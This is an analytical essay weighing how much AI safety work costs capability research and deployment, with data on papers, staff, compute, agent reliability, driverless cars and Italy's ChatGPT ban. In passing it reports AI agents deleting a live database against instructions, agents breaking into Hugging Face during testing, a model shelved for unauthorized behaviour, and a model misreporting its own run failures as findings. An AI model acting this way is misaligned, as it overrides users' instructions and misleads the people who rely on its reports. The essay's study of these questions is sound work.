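Labs seldom stop training a model, but every day they assign people and chips to safety instead of other work. Marcus thinks focusing on catastrophe draws attention away from harms AI is already causing, while Huang fears it drives away investment. How much either complaint matters depends on how much effort worst-case safety takes.

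### How much goes to safety

Safety research has grown quickly. In 2019, 9 of the 2,701 papers accepted at the three main machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) were about safety, or 0.3 percent. At the 2026 meetings of ICLR and ICML, 999 of 11,979 were, or 8.3 percent. A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract, so the exact share depends on how it treated borderline cases. Semafor reported in 2024 on an older count by Georgetown University researchers, which used a different definition. They found that safety made up 2 percent of all AI research, with 5 percent for American authors between 2017 and 2021 and 1 percent for China.

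Few of the conference papers are plainly about catastrophe. Of the 2,328 safety papers since 2019, 657 were on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and 457 were on alignment training. Tests for dangerous capabilities, deception by models, control of untrusted AI and biological risk together accounted for only 101. Interpretability may well help prevent a catastrophe, and this count leaves out a lot of worst-case research that appears in reports and blog posts. Still, anyone who quotes the 8.3 percent as the share devoted to catastrophe is overstating it.

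Counts of people are even less certain. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, compares the labs' investment in safety roles to a rounding error. The column relies on an estimate of about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at four labs, or 3.4 percent, with about 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which used websites, LinkedIn and publications to estimate team sizes, estimated that there were 600 technical safety researchers worldwide, including 15 at OpenAI, plus 500 people in policy, advocacy and similar work.

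The two counts must use different definitions of safety work, because a year of hiring can't explain the difference between 15 and 200. The smaller count is probably also too low, as several readers told its author. By that count, the number of technical safety researchers was growing by about 21 percent a year. One reader thought capability research was growing by 30 to 40 percent, which would mean that safety's share of researchers was shrinking.

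That is compatible with the rise in papers, because most of the new papers come from people outside the dedicated safety organizations. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a known tie to such an organization or one of its funders, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026.

Donors are also giving more. The main philanthropic funders of AI safety expect to give about $1.8 billion in 2026, more than half of it from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Some of this is counted twice, since funders give to one another. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. At that rate, the year's safety philanthropy would cover between two and three weeks of Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure.

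Little of the philanthropic money spent on AI safety would otherwise have gone to improving AI products. AI safety is one of about a dozen causes that Coefficient Giving supports, so money it moved out of AI safety would more likely go to one of the others. If anyone loses out, it may be the people other charities would have helped.

Inside a lab, safety competes with capability research much more directly. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, gives figures on this. Safety work took about 6 percent of the computing power the company used for AI research and development between July 13 and 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). This estimate covers only one company and one week. Anthropic also pointed out that safety research usually needs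 less computing power than frontier training, as IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports, so the figure understates the effort that goes into safety.

Safety teams have sometimes received far less than their employer promised. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI much smarter than people. The team broke up within a year. Lawfare quotes Jan Leike, the team's departing co-leader, as writing that it had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In this case, at least, OpenAI put products ahead of worst-case safety when allocating resources.

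### What moving it all to capability would add

Suppose a lab stopped all its safety work and moved the resources to capability research. If safety's share is *s*, capability research would grow by:

increase = *s* ÷ (1 − *s*)

| Resource | Safety's share | Increase if all of it moved |
|---|---|---|
| Conference papers, 2026 | 8.3% | 9.1% |
| Staff at four labs, early 2026 | 3.4% | 3.5% |
| Anthropic's research computing, one week in July 2026 | 6% | 6.4% |

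If a lab had 6.4 percent more of every resource and its progress rose in proportion, it would finish a year's work about three weeks early. The gain would probably be smaller, because extra researchers and chips tend to add less than the ones before them. The lab would also have to continue some of the safety work, since customers would still want a model that follows instructions.

The staff figure is the most open to objection because it counts everyone at the company, including many people who work in sales. In Epoch AI's analysis of job advertisements, sales and related jobs rose over a year from 17 to 31 percent of open roles at Anthropic and from 18 to 28 percent at OpenAI. If 3,000 of the 11,000 employees build or study models (the 3,000 is invented for illustration), the 373 safety staff are 12 percent of that group, and moving them to other model work would enlarge the rest of the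 group by 14 percent.

Some researchers also produce much more than others, so headcount can understate how much safety work slows capability research. Imagine a lab with 100 researchers, of whom the best ten would produce half of all progress if everyone worked on capability. Six people work on safety, and three of them are among the best ten. Those six could have produced nearly 17 percent of the lab's potential progress, so moving them would speed up capability research by about 20 percent, roughly three times the gain expected from headcount alone. This is a serious objection to estimates based on headcount, but nobody has the data to say how far it applies. An excellent interpretability researcher may also be only average at making training runs faster.

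A small team can affect a lab's work far beyond its own output, for example by finding a dangerous flaw that delays a release hundreds of colleagues have worked on. The shares in the table don't measure this influence or the time chief executives spend on worst-case safety. They do put a rough limit on how many resources are diverted, and that limit looks low. Delays, blocked requests and regulation could still hinder useful progress much more.

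Safety work need not take computing power from capability research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. If the extra computing power for safety comes from the customers' share, capabilities arrive on the same dates as before, and users get worse service in the meantime. In one version of the model, the chance of catastrophe is 25 percent at full speed, and shifting computing power from customers to safety lowers it to 14 percent. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered it by at most one more percentage point. These percentages depend on the model's assumptions, so they aren't forecasts, but they suggest that a lab could reduce risk a lot without slowing capability research.

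### Whether fear of extinction crowds out present harms

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) analyzes the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from real harms. In one version of the claim, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, and the hype then draws attention away from the harm AI does today. Either step could be wrong. The first could be wrong because ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the worry about extinction, and the second because a well-funded company may still care about harms that embarrass it.

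Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the effect on ordinary readers in three online experiments in 2024. The participants were 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

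The extinction headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first study and by a smaller amount in the third that could easily have been chance. If the distraction claim were right, these ratings should have fallen. In every group, people considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

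In one exception, people in the second study who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, so they corrected for the likelihood that some would look true by luck. After the correction, this result just missed the usual threshold for significance. The larger third study found no such drop (the estimate was a rise of 0.11, well within chance). The experiments are good evidence against a strong distraction effect on individual readers, although they don't rule out a small one.

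The experiments also measured worry, which isn't limited in the way a legislator's time is. A person can rate every danger nine out of ten. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* quotes Hoes's careful statement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. Hoes and Gilardi tested members of the public just after they had read a few headlines. It is still an open question whether years of such discussion change what researchers study, what companies fix first or what parliaments find time for. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, makes much the same point, and sets the experiments beside the argument of Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI overlook documented social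 and environmental harms.

A single law can address both current harms and large-scale risks. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans some kinds of social scoring, regulates hiring software, and sets duties for the most capable models because of the large-scale risks they pose. But we can't tell from the act how the negotiators would have used their time if nobody had raised large-scale risks.

Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics mostly collaborate within their own field. *Mind the Gap!* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traced authorship across 6,442 papers on the two subjects from twelve conferences. More than 80 percent of collaborations stayed within one community, and about 5 percent of the papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the links between the two communities. This separation could hurt both fields, since each may be working on problems the other has already solved. But it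 isn't evidence that safety drew researchers away from ethics. If people seldom move between the fields, safety may have grown mostly by attracting people who would never have studied ethics.

The line between work on worst-case risks and work on current systems is also less clear in actual research than in the debate about it. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed the peer-reviewed literature on safety and found a great deal of research on practical problems in current systems, such as robustness and interpretability.

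### What AI researchers want

AI researchers would be well placed to notice if worst-case concern were drawing people, money and attention away from useful work, but most of them want more safety research. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. About 70 percent said safety research should have a higher priority than it did. The share was 49 percent in a similar survey in 2016, 69 percent in 2022, and 72 percent in the newer survey that Alexander cites.

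Grace and colleagues collected their answers in the autumn of 2023, when safety made up 1.5 percent of conference papers. Someone who wanted more then might be satisfied now that the share is over five times as high, but there is little sign of that in the 72 percent from 2024, even though the share had already reached 4.2 percent by then. Only about 15 percent of the researchers they contacted took part, and people who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer. The question also defined safety research broadly enough to include interpretability and policy research on how the public can benefit from AI, so a researcher could want much more of it and still think talk of extinction is a waste of time.

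### The claim that worst-case concern sped AI up

Some people in the AI safety movement make the opposite complaint to Huang's. They think worst-case concern has made AI arrive sooner, because people who feared powerful AI helped found the companies now building it.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, called AI his "number 1 risk for this century" in 2011. He and Demis Hassabis met Peter Thiel, one of DeepMind's first investors, through a conference linked to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is perhaps the best-known person warning of AI catastrophe. Elon Musk, who feared both AI and Google's control of it, helped fund OpenAI when it began in 2015. Sam Altman, who started it with him, had written that year that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a company that would put safety first. Jaan Tallinn invested early in both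 DeepMind and Anthropic, and he also funds efforts to restrict AI. Career advisers in the safety movement sent engineers to the labs.

In 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that he thought Yudkowsky, one of OpenAI's fiercest critics, had done more than anyone else to accelerate artificial general intelligence. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped DeepMind get funding and influenced the decision to start OpenAI.

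Anthropic's reputation for safety still attracts recruits, such as Leike, who moved from OpenAI (Fortune, 2025). Most of them would probably have stayed in AI anyway, so their moves strengthen one lab at the expense of another. But a strong third competitor at the frontier puts more pressure on the first two.

Safety research also helped turn language models into products, which offsets some of any slowdown that worst-case concern has caused in useful AI. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people which of two short clips looked more like a backflip. They wanted a way to give machines goals that nobody can write down as a formula. OpenAI later used the technique to train InstructGPT and then ChatGPT, which set off the present boom in investment.

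It is very hard to estimate how much sooner AI arrived because of worst-case concern. Fear of extinction played no part in the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by Google's researchers, and a company would surely have built a good chatbot eventually. Concern about safety has also delayed products. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research rather than release it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November. If Anthropic had been less cautious, the boom might have begun half a year earlier.

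### Whether safety researchers should avoid capability work

This history has left safety researchers divided over what they should work on. One side wants them to avoid work that also makes models more capable, because thousands of other people are already paid to do that and there are too few safety researchers to help them. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* takes a moderate version of this position, advising researchers to improve safety relative to capability. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, went further in 2018, when it decided to keep most of its new research private by default.

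Even research that only tries to understand models can help improve them. Interpretability researchers at Anthropic described "induction heads", parts of a model that spot a repeated pattern and continue it. In 2022, academics tested for this ability while designing H3, an alternative to the transformer that they hoped would handle long texts more efficiently.

The other side replies that a safety method is of little use if labs won't adopt it, and that labs are much more likely to adopt one that also improves the product. Researchers who keep away from the frontier may also end up studying the wrong systems, as Amodei says they would have in 2023. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023) defends work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) along similar lines. Christiano thinks its effect on the overall pace of AI was probably small. Without it, he argues,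 people would have kept underestimating what models could do, and would have faced a more sudden change when they found out.

The two sides would need to know how much time a new method saves safety researchers and how much sooner it makes dangerous AI arrive. Suppose researchers need 48 more months to learn how to control a dangerous kind of AI that will arrive in 40 months. A new method saves them 6 months but also improves models, so the dangerous AI arrives 2 months sooner. The gap shrinks from 8 months to 4, and they should publish the method. If it made the dangerous AI arrive 7 months sooner instead, the gap would grow to 9 months, and they should keep the method to themselves.

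Nobody can measure either number in advance, and people still disagree about both for human feedback, nearly ten years after the backflip experiment. Those who think human feedback mainly set off a race believe it brought a few months of safety progress and did terrible harm. Christiano thinks it was a basic method that researchers had to get working before they could study the harder problems.

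## What holds back useful deployment

If concern about safety holds back quality, many of the faults in AI's work should come from safety measures. For example, a model might refuse part of a job, or a filter might hand the job to a weaker model. Several groups have recently given AI real work and recorded the faults in the results.

### What goes wrong in real work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested six AI agents on projects that human freelancers had already completed, including animations, floor plans, games and data analysis. The median project had taken a freelancer 11.5 hours. Evaluators compared the two versions and judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. In October 2025 the best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects.

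Agents have improved a lot since then. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic's November 2026 announcement of Fable 5.2 reports 41.3 percent for that model. Some of the earlier gain came from better scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools. Labs also added much stronger safeguards during those 13 months, so restrictions probably weren't what kept the agents of 2025 near zero.

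The evaluators' written reasons from about 400 evaluations show what was wrong with the early work. One piece of work could have several faults.

| Fault | Share of AI work affected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Childlike drawings made of simple shapes |
| Incomplete | 35.7% | A video of 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes |
| Corrupted files | 17.6% | Empty files |
| Inconsistencies | 14.8% | A house that looks different in each view |

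Refusals don't appear among these categories. A few could have been counted as "incomplete", but a model has little reason to refuse to draw a floor plan. Mazeika and colleagues trace many of the failures to agents' inability to check their own work and fix mistakes, especially when checking means looking, listening or trying something out.

Epoch AI ran a similar test on its own work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes how six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and planning experiments. Each model had roughly the information a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without human help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the standards Epoch sets for its staff. Epoch would still have rejected or revised every piece if an employee had submitted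 it.

The mistakes were mostly failures of judgment. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it gave the models it was testing so little room to respond that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 crammed too much into its chart, even though it had plenty of Epoch's graphics to use as examples. The models did better at well-defined work such as coding. Fable 5.1 made basic charts so dependably that Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it.

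*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six newer models met Epoch's employee standard either. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's capability index. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

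Caution might partly explain only one of these faults, settling for a first attempt, because OpenAI had recently shelved a model whose persistence came with unauthorized behaviour. Weak judgment is the more likely explanation, since redrafting a research plan breaks no rules. Fable 5.2 has strict biology and cybersecurity filters and still did much better than Astra.

The same weakness shows up in AI research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to discover a training technique as good as one in a recent paper by human researchers. The agents ran experiments using thousands of dollars of computing time, but their best result achieved only 15 percent of the human method's improvement. Models also struggle with ordinary office files. The best model scored 38.3 percent on a test of professional spreadsheet work in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*. Safeguards against bioweapons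 should have very little effect on that score.

### Capable but unreliable

An agent that can do a job may not do it dependably. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) give the example of a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a customer's live database despite instructions not to. They argue that developers rely too much on average success rates, which hide the differences between agents that matter most to users.

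One of their measures is consistency. Someone runs each task several times and records *p*, the share of attempts that succeed:

consistency = (2*p* − 1)², averaged over all tasks

Suppose one agent has a 90 percent chance of success at each of ten tasks. Its consistency is (2 × 0.9 − 1)², or 0.64. Another agent always succeeds at nine of the tasks and always fails at the tenth, so its consistency is 1. Both have an average success rate of 90 percent. But a company can give the second agent the nine tasks it always completes and assign the tenth to a person, while the company has to check everything the first agent does.

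Rabanser and colleagues also measure robustness, which is how much of its success rate an agent keeps when conditions change slightly. An agent that can handle the request "cancel my subscription" should also be able to handle "end my plan". Predictability is whether an agent's confidence matches its results, so that users know when to check its work.

Their fourth category, safety, covers how often an agent breaks rules while doing a legitimate task and how much harm this causes. They leave it out of the overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1 percent would still have an excellent average.

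In a February study of 15 models on two benchmarks, accuracy improved greatly over 24 months of releases, but reliability improved only slightly. The leading developers' models had similar reliability scores. If caution were the main cause of unreliability, the more cautious developers' models should have scored noticeably worse. This is useful evidence against the crowding-out claim, though the study predates Fable 5 and the big gains on freelance work.

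The data company Toloka sets a stricter test for agents doing business tasks such as travel support, requiring an agent to succeed in all five of its attempts at a task. An agent with a 90 percent chance of success on each attempt would pass only 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). Toloka calls Fable 5 the most capable business agent it has measured, but also says in its report's headline that "the blind spots didn't move".

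Company demonstrations usually show one success, which is poor evidence of reliability. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt had grown to many thousands of lines and that Google hadn't said how many attempts it took to write. They still counted the project as further evidence that agents can work for very long periods without getting stuck.

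### How much of the shortfall comes from caution

A safeguard can lower quality without anyone noticing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that when Fable 5's filters flagged a request in Claude Code, the older Opus 4.8 took over, and the program recorded the switch in a separate log rather than in the answer. An evaluator who looked only at the finished work would have blamed Fable for any mistakes Opus made.

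A rough calculation gives an idea of how much this could matter. Fable 5.2 fails on 58.7 percent of the freelance projects. Suppose safeguards interrupt 5 percent of all projects, the ceiling Anthropic gave for Fable 5's sessions, and that every one of those would otherwise have succeeded:

share of failures caused by safeguards = 5 ÷ 58.7 ≈ 9 percent

The first assumption could be too low, because a long project gives a filter many chances to trigger. But Fable 5.2 blocks much less than Fable 5.1 did, and the second assumption is certainly too high, since the model fails most projects anyway. For ordinary work, caution probably accounts for well under a tenth of the failures and weak reliability for nearly all the rest. For biologists and security specialists, caution probably accounts for most of the failures, because the filters block most of their requests.

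Safety training could also make models less reliable in subtler ways. It may contribute to chat models' poorly calibrated confidence, but post-training also teaches helpfulness and style, which could contribute too.

Some of the worst reliability failures come from too little caution. The NYC chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice, another example from Rabanser and colleagues, would have been more useful if it had declined to answer, and an agent that deletes a database would be more useful if it asked first.

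### What users say and what they do

Rabanser and colleagues cite a global study by Anthropic of more than 80,000 people, in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI. This category included invented facts, inaccuracies and the work of checking answers. People also complained about over-refusal, but less often.

In a US Census Bureau survey from late 2023 and early 2024, businesses with no plans to adopt AI most often said that it didn't apply to what they do. Many would probably answer differently now, and a business owner who has never tried AI may not know whether it applies.

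Stated concerns are also a poor guide to behaviour. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled, so unreliability isn't keeping most people from using it. It seems to affect what they use it for. Suppose a task takes an employee 60 minutes, and checking an AI's version takes 15. If the AI's version is wrong, the employee does the task from scratch. With a success rate of *p*, the expected time is:

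time = 15 + 60 × (1 − *p*)

Suppose a task takes an hour by hand, checking the AI's attempt takes 15 minutes, and a failed attempt has to be redone by hand. The AI then saves time whenever its chance of success is above 25 percent. If checking takes 45 minutes, that chance has to be above 75 percent. People can therefore get a lot out of an unreliable model for work they can check at a glance, such as a draft email or a chart, but very little for a legal opinion, which is slow to check. A missed error can also do far more harm than the loss of an hour, which is a good reason to limit what an agent may do without approval.

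Price also limits use. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, say that Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks. Safeguards add to a lab's costs, but Anthropic's newer filters add very little. Stewart describes Epoch research which found that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than it has for any other transformative technology. Besides price and reliability, deployment depends on changes to products, workflows and rules, which Kapoor and Narayanan emphasise are slow.

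### Whether safety sells

Anthropic markets itself on safety, and its revenue rose to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported on. In the second quarter, revenue rose about 144 percent over the previous quarter, even though Anthropic was withholding Mythos from general release for most of that quarter. Caution didn't prevent growth, though the company might have grown faster if it had sold Mythos sooner.

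This doesn't show that customers were paying for safety. Anthropic also had some of the most capable models and a popular coding tool when companies were handing more of their programming to AI. OpenAI was short of computing power and had to turn away some new subscribers. Any of these could explain much of Anthropic's growth. Its reputation for safety may have helped indirectly by attracting good engineers, as Amodei says.

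A fair test of whether customers pay for safety would offer them two models that differ only in their safeguards. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 come close. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and organizations go through a vetting process to get it. These customers are mostly specialists, but they show that some buyers will go to considerable trouble to avoid a safeguard. Customers probably pay for safety that makes an agent dependable, but there is much less evidence that they pay for protection against bioweapons.

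The US government has also penalised Anthropic for one of its safety policies. Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August a federal court in California found that a separate designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on September 25 an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

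The appeals court's majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The ruling creates a problem for any lab, because a developer needs some control over a model in use to monitor it or update its safeguards, and a customer like the Pentagon may see that control as a way for the supplier to interfere.

Safety failures can also be expensive. On November 16 California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The suit could take years, and OpenAI may win. But if courts hold labs responsible for such attacks, good safeguards will become worth paying for even when customers don't ask for them.

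### What driverless cars show

The same choice has been measured better for driverless cars, because regulators count crashes. A company can put its cars on the road when they are slightly safer than human drivers, or wait until they are nearly perfect. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND compared allowing the cars on U.S. roads once they were 10 percent safer than the average driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. In many of their scenarios, waiting led to hundreds of thousands more deaths over 30 years.

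The direct benefit of an early start is modest. Crashes kill roughly 40,000 Americans a year. If cars that were 10 percent safer drove a tenth of all miles, they would save about 400 lives a year. Much of the benefit in RAND's scenarios comes later, because the cars improve with experience and spread sooner. These scenarios are the strongest quantitative support for the critics' view that people learn to make a technology safe by using it.

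An early fleet can deliver this benefit only if it stays on the road, and Cruise's did not. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her too, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later California suspended the company's driverless permits and accused it of misrepresenting its cars' safety. Cruise stopped all driverless operations, and its chief executive resigned. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the company.

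Both the crash and Cruise's handling of it contributed to the company's downfall. Cruise failed to tell regulators promptly about the dragging, and it later admitted giving federal investigators a false report. With the same car but more honest managers, the company might have survived.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, expanded more slowly at first. It provided 10,000 rides a week in May 2023, as eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports, and 250,000 by April 2025. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 95 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about 3 instead of 58. By the same comparison, they had 93 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

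Waymo did this analysis itself, but it used legally required crash reports that other researchers can check. Its human benchmark covers similar vehicles and streets, and Waymo adjusts it for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Waymo doesn't correct for serious crashes that human drivers never report, which probably makes people look safer than they are. But Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The cars also haven't driven far enough to tell us much about deaths. Americans die on the roads at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over the same distance.

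Waymo's safety results have improved as its cars have driven more miles. eWeek reported 85 percent fewer serious injuries over 56 million miles, and the figure has since risen to 92, 94 and now 95 percent. The cars may be learning from experience, as RAND expected, but new routes could explain some of the change, and so could chance, because serious crashes are so few.

This record supports both sides. Every month in which Waymo could safely have expanded but didn't meant more injuries. When its cars were driving about 4 million miles a week, Waymo estimated that they prevented one serious-injury crash every 8 days, or about 46 a year. But a careless launch can lose more than it gains. Suppose launching a year early prevents 46 serious crashes, but might also cause a scandal that keeps the fleet off the road for five years:

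crashes prevented by launching early = 46

crashes no longer prevented after a scandal = 5 × 46 = 230

Launching early is then worthwhile only if the chance of such a scandal is below 20 percent (46 ÷ 230). The threshold would be lower if the fleet would otherwise have kept growing during those five years, or if the early cars were less safe than the later ones. It would be higher if a rival's cars replaced the fleet.

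Regulators would have much worse information for making such a choice about AI agents. Waymo has to report even minor crashes, and police records show how often human drivers have serious ones. Nobody keeps comparable records of how often office workers make mistakes such as deleting the wrong database, so a company usually has to guess whether an agent is already safer than its staff.

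## What a delay costs and what it can buy

Nobody measures what people lose while a better AI system stays in the lab. The closest thing to a measurement comes from Italy, where people temporarily lost access to ChatGPT in 2023. On March 31, the country's data protection authority ruled that ChatGPT broke privacy law, and OpenAI blocked users in Italy. It restored access on April 28, after adding age checks and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training.

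### Four weeks without ChatGPT

Italy banned ChatGPT without warning and for reasons unrelated to how useful it was, so economists could treat the ban as a natural experiment. They compared how much Italians' work changed when the ban began with how much work changed in nearby countries that still had ChatGPT, and took the difference as the effect of the ban.

For the first estimate, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied about 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria and France. They measured output by releases, which are finished versions of a program that other people can install. They reported that releases by Italian users fell by around 50 percent in the first two business days and then recovered. But only about 2.4 percent of these programmers published a release on a typical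 day. The fall appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organization, and broader counts of their activity showed no clear change.

Italians also found ways around the ban within days. On the first working day, Google searches for VPNs, which can hide a user's country, rose 52 points on a 100-point scale. Use of the hardest-to-block entrances to Tor, an anonymity network, rose about 9 percent that week. Kreitmeir and Raschky thought programmers might have produced less because they were busy regaining access to ChatGPT.

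A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced this paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which compared four working days before the ban with four during it for more than 36,000 users. It no longer found an overall fall in output. Less experienced programmers did slightly more without ChatGPT, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes, perhaps because the ChatGPT of the time gave beginners faulty code and they couldn't spot the faults. Experienced programmers resolved fewer bug reports and similar issues.

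Four days is a short time in software development. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks. Productivity, measured by new projects and code changes, fell by 6.4 percent during Italy's ban. It fell by 15.2 percent among the quarter of users who had joined GitHub most recently, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky found for beginners. The two studies defined beginners differently and compared Italy with different countries, so it is hard to say which finding about beginners is right.

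Over 20 working days, a 6.4 percent loss is about 1.3 days of work per programmer. The loss for regular users of ChatGPT was probably larger. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that some of the programmers may never have used ChatGPT and others may have kept using it through a VPN.

Investors seem to have taken the ban seriously. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found that shares in Italian firms whose work ChatGPT could do or speed up performed about 9 percent worse during the ban than shares in less exposed firms. Small and new firms suffered most, though the Italian market as a whole didn't move significantly. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues also found, in *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, that financial analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts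 covering the same companies.

Losing a tool disrupts work that people have built around it, and waiting for a new one doesn't, so the Italian figures overstate the harm from a delay in that respect. But they also understate it, because the ChatGPT of April 2023 was far weaker than today's agents, and a VPN can't give people access to a model that a lab hasn't released. Counts of code changes also leave out late cures, the loss that matters most to people like Andreessen.

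### Two ways to get a drug wrong

Drug regulators have dealt with this problem for decades. They can approve a harmful drug or hold back a good one, and the public notices the first mistake much more than the second. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women in other countries took for morning sickness. The drug left more than 10,000 babies with severe malformations, and Kelsey became a national hero. When a reviewer delays a good heart drug for two years, newspapers can't print photographs of the victims, because nobody knows which patients the drug would have saved.

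Regulators therefore have a reason to be too slow, and some evidence suggests the FDA was. A 1992 law let it charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers with the money, and approvals sped up. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that patients gained between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life from getting drugs earlier. They estimated that drugs that later proved unsafe cost at most 56,000 years of life, which is 40% of their lowest estimate of the gain.

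This supports the complaint that caution has uncounted victims. But the FDA sped up largely by paying more people to do the checking, so the result isn't a reason to check less. The equivalent for AI would be more testers and more computing power for safety tests, which could shorten the wait before each release.

The comparison with drugs fits AI badly for the worst outcomes. A dangerous drug mostly harms the people who take it, and a regulator can withdraw it once enough of them fall ill. But a model that helps someone spread a disease harms people who have never used it, and its developer can't recall weights that others have downloaded. A drug also does nothing in storage, while AI agents can act on outside systems during a test, as OpenAI's did when they broke into Hugging Face. Finally, drug trials count how often something goes wrong among many patients, which is impossible for an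 event that would happen only once.

The comparison works much better for ordinary products, such as tutoring systems or the driverless cars in RAND's scenarios, because their developers can release them early, count the failures and withdraw them if necessary.

### A break-even calculation

About 60 million people die each year, out of roughly 8.2 billion. Suppose advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths. A year's delay then costs 6 million lives. On the other side is the chance that AI kills everyone. The delay saves more lives than it costs, on average, if it lowers that chance by more than:

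6 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.07 percentage points

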